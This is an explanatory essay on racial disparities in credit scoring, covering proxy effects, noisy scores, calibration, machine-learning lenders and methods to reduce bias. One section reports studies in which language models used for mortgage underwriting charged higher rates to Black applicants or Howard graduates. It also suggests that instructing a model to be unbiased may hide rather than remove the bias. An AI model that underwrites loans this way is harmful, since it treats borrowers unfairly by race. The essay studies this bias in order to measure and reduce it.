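The researchers considered several ways childhood could affect later repayment. One was financial knowledge, which explains little of the racial gap. In a Federal Reserve survey, adjusting for answers to three standard questions on interest, inflation and spreading risk reduced the Black-white gap in missed payments only from 18.5 to 17.7 points.

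Help between relatives and friends looks more important. In the online survey, Black respondents were 11 points more likely than white respondents with similar education and backgrounds to have missed a payment in the past year. Adjusting for how much money people gave to others and how much they could borrow from people they knew cut the gap to 8 points. Also adjusting for how often people had been asked for help cut it to 2 points, but with only 702 respondents, that estimate could be off by nearly 8 points in either direction.

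Bakker and colleagues doubt that the transfers explain the gap, because the amounts people gave no longer mattered once the number of requests was included. Frequent requests may just show that everyone a person knows is short of money. That reading would still support a version of the savings example, in which the unrecorded cause of default was having no relatives who could help. It would also mean that the cause lies in other people's finances.

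The researchers' remaining suggestion is that children learn local ways of handling debt. People in north Texas, for instance, are more likely than other Americans to take out large car loans and fall behind on them. Children who moved to places with a particular pattern of missed payments, such as more on car loans than on credit cards, tended to develop the same pattern. A general shortage of money wouldn't produce such specific differences, but local lenders might if they market some loans more heavily than others. They call the idea a hypothesis and say they do not mean innate differences between groups.

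### Whether costly credit causes default

A low score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes a loan harder to repay. Scores might therefore help cause the defaults they predict, and lenders who charge Black borrowers more might cause part of the racial gap in repayment.

Bakker and colleagues think unfair terms can explain little of the racial gap in repayment among young adults, because most of their missed payments are on phone and utility bills, whose terms are much the same for everyone. Most student loans also have standard terms set by the government. This is a strong argument that unfair terms are not why people miss these particular bills.

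This argument is less convincing for a household's overall budget, since an expensive car loan leaves less money for the phone bill. In Federal Reserve survey data, Black borrowers paid car loan rates about 2.3 percentage points higher than white borrowers with the same income, though this comparison doesn't adjust for credit scores. On a five-year, $20,000 loan, raising the rate from 5.4% to 7.7% adds about $22 a month. That could cause some missed bills, but it could hardly account for a 37-point gap.

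Payday loans, pawnshops and similar services cost much more. About 7% of Black adults had used a payday loan in the past year, compared with 2% of white adults. In the online survey, adjusting for the use of these services more than halved the racial gap in missed payments. But people often go to a payday lender because they are already behind, so the missed payments could have led to the borrowing. The researchers did not measure how a lower credit score affects repayment and left that for later work.

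### The same score and different outcomes

The last column of the table on scores shows that, among people who started with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people became seriously late within four years. The score was therefore not calibrated by race, and it understated the difference in missed payments between the groups. The discrepancy was largest among people in their early to mid twenties, shrank by age 30 as credit files filled up, and then stayed about the same.

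The researchers fitted their own model to the credit files and found much the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to one company's formula. A race-blind model that uses only credit files would therefore predict missed payments better if it could infer people's race. Such a model meets Prince and Schwarcz's condition, at least when it predicts serious lateness on any debt or bill. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the Black-white gap would widen from 100 points to about 130 if the score also used race.

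Adding income and savings would make race less informative, but race might still help predict repayment. Among people with similar credit scores in the survey sample, the racial gap in missed payments was 18 points, and income and wealth explained 42% of it. Excluding people who lived with their parents, the gap was 13 points, and income and wealth explained 22% of it. About 10 points remained unexplained in both cases, which is the closest the study comes to estimating c. This figure is based on a few thousand people and the rough measures of savings described above. It would probably be smaller for default on a particular loan, because fewer people default on any one loan than fall behind on something.

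VantageScore's owner had reported in 2022 that the score showed no such racial discrepancy. The company had estimated race from the racial make-up of each zip code. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result with the same method and found that it came mainly from using zip codes in place of people's actual race.

Among people who were never seriously late between 2016 and 2020, white people started with an average score of 735. The average was 75 points lower for Black people, 36 points lower for Hispanic people and 17 points higher for Asian people. So the score lacked balance as well as calibration, and no score can have both while the groups fall behind at different rates.

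Part of the 75 points reflects late payments before 2016. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) gives figures from an earlier version of the study for people with spotless records both before and after the score. Among them, Black people scored over 30 points lower than white people at age 25, and the difference shrank by more than half by middle age. The 2026 version puts the gap at 16 points for people with no late payment since 1997, but the averages behind it, 551 for white people and 535 for Black people, are hard to believe because they are lower than the scores of people who later fell seriously behind.

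Scores, if anything, favour the average Black borrower with a score of 650, and defenders of risk-based lending can cite the 61% and 47% figures to show this. That does not help the 39% of these borrowers who did not fall behind, and a lender that corrected the score by race would treat them worse.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Its repayment records therefore cover only approved applicants, who may differ from rejected ones with similar files. If loan officers held Black applicants to a stricter standard, those they approved would be unusually likely to repay, and the records would understate the racial gap in default among all applicants. A looser standard would have the opposite effect. Either kind of selection would affect a model trained on these records.

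Blattner and Nelson (2021) dealt with this problem in two ways in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of mortgage applicants that used credit files for 50 million people. The simpler way was to look at rejected applicants' other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card, so the researchers could see whether they fell 90 days behind on it within two years of applying. Among approved applicants, falling behind on another debt was a good indicator of trouble with the mortgage itself. But it can't show how a rejected applicant would have coped with a payment as large as a mortgage.

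Blattner and Nelson's other method uses the increase in lending before bank examinations. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to check how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more there shortly before an examination. The additional borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes 10 more loans than usual and has three more defaults, the default rate among these borrowers is 30%. Using data mostly from people refinancing a mortgage, Blattner and Nelson estimated rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. These similar rates suggest that banks were not demanding lower risk from minority applicants.

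### Noisier scores

Blattner and Nelson used applicants' other debts to show that an earlier version of VantageScore ranked minority applicants less accurately. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. They describe the score as noisier for these groups, meaning that it overestimates and underestimates a person's real risk by larger amounts.

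One possible reason credit models are less accurate for minority applicants is that the models have more data on the majority or can't use race. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for each group and by giving minority applicants more weight in training. Neither change noticeably narrowed the difference in accuracy, whether they used a simple regression or machine learning.

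Differences in applicants' credit files explained more of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. (This doesn't contradict the similar averages that Bakker and colleagues found at age 30, since a group can have a similar average and still include many thin files.) The score was also less accurate for people with a past default or without a mortgage. Together, these differences accounted for 46% of the gap between minority and other applicants.

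The remaining gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. In a version dated nearly two months later, Blattner and Nelson report that adding payday-loan records did not reduce this gap, and suggest that first defaults are harder to predict in some groups. Earlier research had found that minority and low-income workers' earnings fall more in recessions, and credit files cannot show who will lose a job in the next year.

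*Credit Scores*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports more encouraging results for better models. For young, low-income and minority borrowers, its machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score, mainly because it handled poor data better. The two results are compatible if a better model improves predictions for these groups without making them as accurate as predictions for other borrowers.

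### How noise lowers approvals

Noise alone can produce a large disparity. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, half with a 2% risk of default and half with an 18% risk. A lender can sort 90% of applicants correctly in group A, where credit files are long, but only 70% in group B, where files are thin. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 6%.

| | Group A, long files | Group B, thin files |
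|---|---|---|
| Sorted as low risk | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, really low risk | 450 | 350 |
| Average risk of those sorted as low risk | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Approved | 500 | 0 |

The groups default at the same rate, yet the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B. There is no proxy effect here, because once the lender knows whether a file is thin, an applicant's race adds nothing to the prediction. Removing the influence of race from the model would therefore change nothing. The low-risk members of group B would benefit if the lender had more information about them.

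Real lenders face less extreme differences. Blattner and Nelson modeled mortgage lending by a lender that combines a credit score with other information, such as down payment size, and gives less weight to noisier signals. In this model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as other applicants' raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the gain came from approving people whose real risk was already acceptable. The improvement was smaller for low-income applicants.

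These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a bell-shaped distribution of risk within each group, and on lenders knowing how noisy each group's scores are. The estimate measures the benefit of equal precision but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. More accounts on file would help with thin files, but not with defaults caused by future job losses.

### When noise gives race something to predict

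Noise is a different problem from proxying, but it can create the conditions for it. If, in the example, 80% of group A and 50% of group B were low-risk and the lender sorted 80% of each group correctly, the true default rate among applicants sorted as low-risk would be 2.9% in group A and 5.2% in group B, because more of those in group B would be high-risk people sorted wrongly. Race would then help to predict default, even though the lender's errors were equally common in both groups and race had no effect on repayment among people with the same true risk. If the lender could sort 95% of each group correctly, the difference would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

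In 2021, Blattner and Nelson also found that minority and other applicants with the same score defaulted at different rates. Their simulations showed that noise can cause this without any systematic error in the score, if the groups' underlying risks differ. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the paper as finding no evidence of miscalibration among mortgage applicants, which conflicts with their own results for the whole population.

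Differences between the studies could account for this. Blattner and Nelson imputed race from names and addresses and put all minorities into one group, which can blur differences between Black and white applicants. Mortgage applicants are also a select group. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the additional information mortgage lenders have, and the way they select borrowers, may offset some of the score's miscalibration.

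Race could still add much to a model even though separate models for each group were no more accurate, because AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's members. In the savings example, a model given the group and one not given it both rank group B's low savers as riskier than its other members. They therefore have the same AUC within group B, although their predictions for people with adequate savings are 8% and 5%. Blattner and Nelson's test shows that race does little to help rank minority applicants against one another, but not whether a model given their race would raise or lower all their predicted risks together.

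## How much of a model's accuracy comes from reconstructing race

Race can improve a race-blind model's predictions only if the model's inputs reveal applicants' race. In its 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve tested whether conventional credit scores relied on race in this way.

### Conventional scores

The companies that sell credit scores keep their formulas secret, so Federal Reserve staff built their own score from the 301,536 credit records they had matched with Social Security data. They then tested for a differential effect by re-estimating the weights, once with race included and once using only the records of non-Hispanic white people.

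People's scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that the variables in conventional scores did not act as proxies for race. Some variables were limited proxies for age, however, which made older people's scores slightly lower and younger people's somewhat higher than they would otherwise have been.

That direction is surprising, since older people tend to have better credit records. But proxying can lower a variable's weight as well as raise it. For example, if older people defaulted more often than younger people with equally long credit histories, a model without age would put too little weight on a long history.

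Avery, Brevoort and Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, returned to the same data in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012). They again found no proxying for race and a limited amount for age. (They used "disparate impact" to mean a proxy effect, which is narrower than its legal meaning.)

The 2007 report also found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. Race therefore helped predict late payment beyond what the score could, but the score's variables weren't supplying that information. Both findings can be true if a credit record reveals little about a person's race.

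In the savings example, 75% of low savers belong to group B, compared with 25% of everyone else. If we assign each applicant the probability of being in group B given their savings, the average is 62.5% for people in group B and 37.5% for people in group A. The difference between these averages, s, is 0.25. It would be 0 if the inputs revealed nothing about group membership and 1 if they identified everyone's group.

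In an accurate race-blind model, proxying adds c × s to the gap between the groups' average predictions. Here c is the extra risk in group B among people with the same recorded finances, and s is how well the model's inputs reveal race, with 1 meaning perfectly. If c is 4 points, proxying through savings alone adds 1 point to the gap. If the model also uses postcode and postcodes are perfectly segregated, s rises to 1 and proxying adds the full 4 points.

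Models built on conventional credit files seem to get a fairly small share of their accuracy from reconstructing race. Bakker and colleagues estimated that adding race to the score would widen the Black-white gap, which would not happen if the files already identified people's race.

The Federal Reserve's test is good evidence about the scorecards of its time. But its records date from 2003 and 2004, and a scorecard that adds up points can't use combinations of variables that indicate race only when taken together.

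### Scores and neighbourhoods

Researchers without access to Social Security data can instead use the racial make-up of ZIP codes to run such a test, as Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*. They examined the VantageScores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina in March 2010 and ranked their ZIP codes by the white share of mortgage applicants. The average score was 648 in the tenth of the sample whose ZIP codes had the lowest white share and 708 in the tenth with the highest.

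They then fitted a regression that predicts each person's score from 13 features of the credit file, such as missed payments, the age of accounts and recent applications for credit. The regression explained about 75% of the variation in scores. In the areas with the lowest white share, people had never paid late on 77% of their accounts, compared with 88% in the areas with the highest. By the regression's weights, that difference corresponds to 25 points, and a difference in the share of accounts past due corresponds to another 5. Payment history therefore corresponds to about half of the 60-point gap.

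The next step is to add the neighbourhood's racial make-up to the regression. If people with identical credit files score lower in Black neighbourhoods, the secret formula may be using something that its published inputs don't account for.

This regression is a useful check on a secret formula, but it can't detect an ordinary proxy effect because it predicts people's scores, not whether they repay. Suppose a score penalised customers of the shop in the first section only because shopping there is linked with race. The regression would attribute their lower scores to shopping there, and the neighbourhood's racial make-up would explain nothing more.

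The check could also raise a false alarm. Suppose the formula penalises very high card balances especially heavily, and such balances are more common in Black neighbourhoods. A regression with one fixed weight for balances would miss the extra penalty, and the neighbourhood variable would pick it up instead.

Courts have been wary of evidence based on neighbourhoods. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), the plaintiff showed that an oil company's credit-scoring system accepted fewer applicants in Atlanta ZIP codes with more non-white residents. A federal court held that this did not establish even an initial case. One problem is that the racial makeup of an area's applicants can differ from that of its residents. In the North Carolina areas with the lowest white share, white people made up 28% of residents but 43% of mortgage applicants, so Sandy and colleagues used both figures.

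They also argue that secrecy could weaken a lender's legal defence, because it is hard to show that a variable serves a business purpose if nobody can tell which variables the model relies on.

### Splitting the gain from machine learning

Fuster and colleagues tested triangulation directly, using 9.37 million American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They trained logistic regressions and random forests to predict default from ordinary mortgage variables, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They fitted each kind of model with and without race, which mortgage lenders have to report.

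An article on the economics website VoxEU explains how to use these models to split the gain in accuracy from a logistic regression without race to a random forest with race. The first step adds race to the regression, and the second keeps race but replaces the regression with the random forest. If random forests were more accurate mainly because they recovered race, adding race to the regression would produce most of the improvement.

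In a 2018 draft of their study, Fuster and colleagues estimated that reconstructing race produced less than 10% of the improvement from machine learning on each of three measures of accuracy. In a 2020 draft, they wrote that the share could be as high as 30%. In the article they published in 2022, they also found that machine learning changed the differences in interest rates mainly because of its flexibility, meaning its ability to fit real relationships that a simpler model gets wrong.

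The test works even if the random forest can guess race well. Gillis found that ordinary mortgage variables predict race better than zip codes do, so a flexible model could probably recover much of it. But the regression in the first step receives race itself, which is more informative than any reconstruction, and its accuracy still improves only a little.

The result depends on the order of the steps, although VoxEU reports that the order did not change the overall conclusion. The invented cases from earlier show why the order matters. In the flexibility case, people with extreme values of x have a higher risk whatever their group. In the triangulation case, blue borrowers have an 11% risk and red borrowers a 5% risk, whatever their x. The table gives the share of the total reduction in average squared error that comes from adding race.

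| | Race added first | Race added last |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility case | 17% | 0% |
| Triangulation case | 100% | 83% |

In the flexibility case, race has no effect on default, but adding it first still produces 17% of the improvement. This is because more blue borrowers have extreme values of x, and a straight-line model can account for this only through their group. In the triangulation case, adding race last understates its role because the flexible model has already recovered some information about race from x.

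Adding race first therefore tends to overstate triangulation in cases like these, which makes a share below 10% more convincing. But it can understate the role of race when another variable's effect differs between groups, as in the earlier example, where low savings added more risk in group B. A regression with a single weight for race would capture only the average difference between the groups. A random forest could also capture how the variable's effect differs between them, and the method would attribute that gain in accuracy to flexibility.

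### Who gains from the new models

Machine learning can affect racial groups differently even if triangulation is minor. Fuster and colleagues found that the random forest predicted a lower risk than the logistic regression for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

They then put both sets of predictions into a model of a competitive mortgage market. In that model, more people in disadvantaged groups got mortgages under machine learning, but interest rates differed more, both between and within racial groups.

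Sorting borrowers more finely can both increase approvals and widen gaps in price. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. A simple model predicts 12% for all 100 applicants in one group and 8% for all 100 in another, so the lender rejects everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. If a better model splits the first group into halves with 6% and 18% risks, and the second into halves with 5% and 11% risks, the first group gains 50 approvals and the second loses 50. Finer sorting helps the first group because the lender had been rejecting everyone in it. But its approved applicants have a 6% risk, compared with 5% in the second group, so a lender that prices by risk would charge them more.

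These results come from a simulated lending market. Actual lenders may have other costs, or other information about applicants, that would change who gets a loan.

### Accuracy and the racial gap

A small gain in accuracy can come with a large change in the gap between groups. In the savings example, adding the postcode raises AUC only from 0.622 to 0.645 but widens the gap in average predictions from 4 points to 7. So even if race contributes less than 10% of an improvement in accuracy, it may contribute more than 10% of a change in disparity. The 2022 article partly addresses this problem by also applying the distinction to interest rates.

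The comparison also starts from a logistic regression, which can have proxy effects of its own, as the one-variable model in the savings example did. Fuster and colleagues measured what changes when a lender replaces such a model, so their split does not count proxy effects that both models share. For example, it would miss a proxy effect in the credit score, one of their inputs, if both models used the score in the same way.

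Their data cover only approved loans from the years after the financial crisis, when lending standards were strict. Including race might improve accuracy by a larger or smaller amount for rejected applicants.

The biggest uncertainty is about lenders with far more data. A standard mortgage file has few variables, while a lender that analyses bank transactions or online behaviour may have thousands. If c is 4 points and s is 0.1 for a mortgage file, proxying adds 0.4 points to the gap between groups. If transaction data raised s to 0.8, proxying would add 3.2 points. But the transactions might also show which applicants receive money from relatives, and if that reduced c to 1 point, proxying would add only 0.8 points. The mortgage results can't show which effect would be larger, because more data can change both s and c.

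### A more favourable result for minority borrowers

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy reach a more optimistic conclusion about who gains. They used Experian credit files for a million American households from 2004 to 2015 and trained a model that combines a neural network with boosted trees. The model uses 79 variables from the credit file to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. To test the model fairly, they trained it on one quarter's data and applied it to files from two years later.

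The model's average AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score. By the model's estimates, the credit score put 41% of people in a risk category that didn't match their real chance of default. These mismatches were most common in the middle and lower categories. The score misplaced 70% of people it rated "near prime", just below the standard for ordinary loans, and 26% of those in the top category.

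The model ranked young and low-income borrowers, and usually minority borrowers, as safer than the conventional score did. The improvement was greatest for those who went on to repay. Length of credit history accounted for 15% of the variation in the score but 8% in the model. New credit and the mix of credit types each accounted for 10% in the score and 5% in the model. Albanesi and Vamossy think these differences explain much of the improvement, because people in these groups often have short histories and apply for credit more often. The amount owed accounted for 30% of the variation in the score and 49% in the model.

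The two studies are compatible because they compare machine learning with different things. Fuster and colleagues replaced one algorithm with another, using the same variables and loans. Albanesi and Vamossy replaced a commercial score, whose owner chose the variables, the training data and any limits on the formula. Some companies, for instance, don't allow a score to fall when a borrower does something generally considered responsible. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the owner's choices rather than from machine learning itself.

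Another difference is that Fuster and colleagues studied people who already had a mortgage, while the credit files cover almost anyone who has borrowed. A better model can do more for people with thin files if the data include many of them. The mortgage study also looked at predicted probabilities, whereas *Credit Scores* looks only at people's rank. A person's rank can improve even if their predicted risk goes up, as long as other people's goes up more.

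Albanesi and Vamossy knew individuals' ZIP codes but not their race, so they could not compare the model fitted with race and without it. An improvement in minority borrowers' ranking does not rule out proxying. Suppose the old score overstated group B's risk by 3 points because it penalised short credit histories too heavily. If a new model removed that error but added a proxy effect of 1 point, group B's estimated risk would still fall by 2 points.

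Another reason to expect limited proxying in this model is that its definition of default excludes debts sent to collections, where many unpaid phone and utility bills end up. Bakker and colleagues found that such bills made up most of the missed payments in their data, so race may add less to a prediction that leaves them out.

### Language models in place of credit models

The models discussed so far are trained on repayment records, so they gain from recovering race only if race helps predict default. A large language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, learns from general text, and a lender could ask it to assess an application without showing it any past loans. A language model used this way lacks that important limit on proxying, because it can learn to associate race with risk from its training text, whether or not the association is true of borrowers.

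In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models from several companies for a decision. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially for applicants with low scores and for riskier loans.

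Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. But this was an easy test of the instruction, because the applicant's race was stated and the model could identify exactly what to ignore. In practice, a lender would leave race out, and the model would have to detect when another detail suggested it.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested how language models set mortgage rates when race is only implied. They created 197 mortgage applicants with realistic combinations of income, debt and credit score, based on 2019 applications to banks in one Federal Reserve district. Then they asked five language models what interest rate to offer each applicant. They ran the models without randomness, so if they changed one detail of an application and asked again, any difference in the rate was due to that detail.

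In the main comparison, they first described each applicant as Black or white. Then they replaced race with the university the applicant had attended, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University (BYU), where less than 1% of students are Black. The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more the models charged the Black applicant than the white applicant, and the Howard graduate than the BYU graduate.

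| Model | Race stated, full application | University stated, credit score only | University stated, full application | Applicants whose rate changed with the university, full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 32 | 1 | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 27 | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | 23 | −13 | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 16 | 24 | 12 | 26% |

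When given a full application, every model charged Howard graduates higher interest rates on average. Cook and Kazinnik compare this with a 2022 study by Popick, which found a racial gap of 6.5 basis points in lending by humans after accounting for similar financial details. Three of the five models had larger gaps. The largest, 16 basis points, comes to about $450 a year on the average simulated loan of $285,000.

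More financial information often reduced the gap, as one would expect if a model uses race to fill in missing facts. But this explanation doesn't fit every model. For the larger Llama model, the gap between universities rose from 1 basis point to 16 when the application contained more information. Command R favoured Howard graduates when it had only a credit score, and favoured BYU graduates when it had the full application.

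The models' answers could also be inconsistent between tasks. When Mistral was given only a credit score and a stated race, it proposed higher rates for Black applicants with low scores but was also more confident that the lender should approve them. A model that had learned a stable relationship between race and default would probably not do both.

Mistral's answers also changed with the race of the loan officer it was prompted to act as. Given only the applicant's credit score and race, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones when acting as a white officer, 37 basis points less as a Black officer, and almost the same as a Latino officer. The applicants' finances were identical in all three tests, so the differences must come from what the model associates with these roles. When the prompt gave the applicant's university instead of race, along with a full application,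 the gaps were between 0 and 3 basis points whichever officer it played.

### Finding race inside the model

Howard and BYU differ in more than the race of their students. BYU belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, almost all of its students are members, and the two universities are in different parts of the country. A model might assign their graduates different rates because of religion, region or information in its training data about graduates' earnings. Testing many pairs of universities would help separate these explanations, but Cook and Kazinnik tested only one.

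They did, however, look for race in the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. They gave a model pairs of sentences identical except for the word "Black" or "white", and subtracted one sentence's numbers from the other's. The pattern common to these differences shows how the model represents race. They then measured how strongly this pattern appeared when the model processed text about a graduate of Howard or BYU.

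The pattern was strong at the university's name and weak elsewhere in the sentence. This is good evidence that the model associates the universities with race, but it doesn't show that this association caused the higher interest rates. A model could encode the fact that Howard is historically Black and still set the rate based on other information.

Adjusting the pattern inside the model is a more direct test of cause. When Cook and Kazinnik did this, the average size of the difference between Howard and BYU graduates fell in nine of ten tests. This suggests that race was influencing the rates, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. For each test, they tried a range of adjustments and kept the one that narrowed the difference most on the same 197 applicants, so some of the reduction could come from that selection.

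They also suggest that telling a model to be unbiased may hide the bias without removing it. Their evidence that race is represented deep inside the models makes this plausible. But none of their main experiments includes such an instruction, so the experiments don't refute the improvement that Bowen and colleagues found.

The five models were among the most widely used open models in the summer of 2024, but much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the size of the gaps may be out of date. The results also varied so much between models that a lender could not assume a newer one would behave like any of these. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model make the whole decision. But a bank might use one to summarise an application or flag possible risks for a loan officer, and a summary could pass on the same association without mentioning race or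 proposing an interest rate.

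## What mitigation has achieved on real credit data

Lenders trying to narrow a racial gap in approvals usually start by deleting variables. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) and the research non-profit FinRegLab tested this on American credit files and found that it achieved very little. Methods that change how a model is trained did better, though almost everyone who has tested them has measured disparities rather than proxy effects.

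### Deleting variables

Blattner and Spiess trained four models to predict which credit-card applicants would default, using a credit bureau's representative sample of American consumers from 2009 to 2017. Two of the models were fairly simple, and the other two, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, used hundreds of variables. Seven companies that sell software for analysing credit models then tried to explain and reduce the models' racial disparities. The research team did the same with free tools.

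Some of the tools correctly identified the variables behind a disparity. When the researchers reweighted the data so that those variables had the same distribution in both groups, the disparity shrank considerably. But deleting the same variables and retraining the model hardly narrowed the gap in predicted default, and often made the model much less accurate. Equalising a variable across groups also makes the groups more alike on correlated variables, whereas deleting it leaves those correlated variables in the data for the model to use as substitutes.

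Choosing which variables to delete is also difficult. Tools that measured only how strongly a variable correlates with race, and not how much the model relies on it, did badly, as did tools that dropped one variable at a time. Two of these weaker tools produced almost entirely different lists of the ten variables most responsible for a disparity. The best tools' lists shared about eight in ten variables for the simple models and nearly six in ten for the complex ones. A lender that screens variables by their correlation with race may therefore delete some that contribute little to its disparity.

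The test put deletion at a slight disadvantage because the credit bureau had masked some of the variables' descriptions. An analyst who knows what a variable means can sometimes replace it with a better measure of the same thing, which the companies could seldom do. Deletion also reduced accuracy in Lam's mortgage experiment, but Lam did not report how much it narrowed the racial gap.

### Automated searches

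The companies' automated tools, which generate many alternative models without first identifying which variables cause the disparity, produced models with smaller disparities and limited losses of accuracy. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that these tools did better than both deletion and reweighting, but that greater fairness may still reduce performance somewhat. Which tool did best depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity.

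Blattner and Spiess also tested whether the improvements would hold if the mix of applicants changed. They built a second set of applicants in which the minority share was about 30% instead of 20%, and the gap in default rates between the groups was 15 percentage points instead of 10. Every model was less accurate and less fair on this set, but the alternatives kept their advantage over the originals and did about as well as models from a fresh search on the new data. The tools also found good alternatives when the researchers withheld race from the new data, although including it helped.

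In Gillis and colleagues' audits on credit data, the fairer models approved a larger share of eventual defaulters among new applicants. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, compared methods on widely used credit datasets and concluded that fairness-aware models balance fairness and accuracy better than ordinary models do.

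Gains may be smaller at a working lender than in the FinRegLab tests. The original models had not gone through a lender's usual rounds of checking and revision, and Blattner and Spiess think the models' disparities were larger than usual, which left more to improve. The researchers also had to impute race, and they put all minorities into one group, so a model could have helped Hispanic applicants and done nothing for Black ones without anyone noticing. The companies had a commercial interest in the result, but the researchers scored every model on data that the companies had not used to build it.

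### Reweighting at a European lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a much better result for reweighting. The data are 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. The disadvantaged group is defined by a mixture of ethnicity and economic position ("ethno-socioeconomic"), so the results are not strictly about race. None of the models received the sensitive traits as inputs.

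| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighting | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

In Alcarva's figures, which describe only one lender, the neural network was more accurate than the regression but had a wider disparity. Blattner and Spiess found that complex models were more accurate than most simple ones and had smaller disparities. Their simple models used relatively few variables, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the algorithm. Whether machine learning widens a disparity seems to depend on the lender and its data.

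Even so, the adversarially trained model in the table was more accurate than the ordinary regression and had a much smaller disparity. A lender still using a regression like this one could improve on both by switching, though a lender already using the neural network would lose some accuracy.

It also matters how the adverse impact ratio rose, because mitigation can raise it while the model still uses proxies. In the savings example, reweighting closed the gap by turning the postcode into a proxy in the other direction. A model that does this and a model that uses no proxies can both have a ratio of 0.85.

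### What a loss of 1.1 points means

A loss of 1.1 points of AUC sounds trivial, but AUC is not a number that anyone lends by. To convert it into loans, assume that repayers' scores and defaulters' scores each follow a bell curve of the same width. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.792 gives a distance of 1.15, and an AUC of 0.781 gives 1.10.

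Now suppose that 10,000 people apply, of whom 1,520 would default, and that the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest predicted risk.

| | AUC | Approved | Defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.792 | 7,000 | 509 |
| 1.1 points lower, same number of approvals | 0.781 | 7,000 | 534 |
| 1.1 points lower, same default rate | 0.781 | 6,750 | 491 |
| Adversarial debiasing, same number of approvals | 0.765 | 7,000 | 569 |

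If the lender keeps approving 7,000 people, losing 1.1 points of AUC means about 25 more defaults, an increase of 5%. If the loans are equal in size and total $1 billion, and the lender loses 60% of each loan that defaults, the extra defaults cost it about $2.1 million. To keep its default rate steady instead, the lender has to reject about 250 more people, most of whom would have repaid. Starting from the regression's AUC instead of the neural network's gives 23 more defaults rather than 25.

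If the disadvantaged group made up a fifth of applicants and the lender approved 7,000 loans, raising the ratio of the group's approval rate to everyone else's from 0.58 to 0.85 would increase the group's approvals from about 890 to 1,230. The lender would accept 25 more defaults, and other applicants would receive about 340 fewer approvals. Whether that burden is small depends on who bears it, but these counts are easier to debate than the figure of 0.011.

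Some lenders would accept the trade. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that rules of thumb in use include accepting an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, or one that still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. If performance is measured by AUC, the reweighted model would meet the first rule. The adversarial model would not, because its AUC is 2.7 points below the neural network's, but it would meet the second at a lender whose earlier system was the regression.

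### Removing a known bias

Researchers who narrow a disparity in real data usually can't tell how much of it came from proxies, because they don't know what the gap would have been without proxies. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of known size. Tenev, of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, took about 2.07 million mortgage applications from 2018 and randomly changed approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate had doubled. Tenev then trained a boosted-tree model to predict the altered decisions from credit scores, debts, income, details of the property and the county.

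The added denials depended only on ethnicity, so a model that didn't receive ethnicity could reproduce them only by inferring it from other variables. The experiment therefore tests directly for a proxy effect. Tenev set each model's cutoff to deny about 7.2% of all applicants, the denial rate in the altered data.

| | AUC, judged against the real decisions | Hispanic applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
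|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | | 19.3% | 6.2% |
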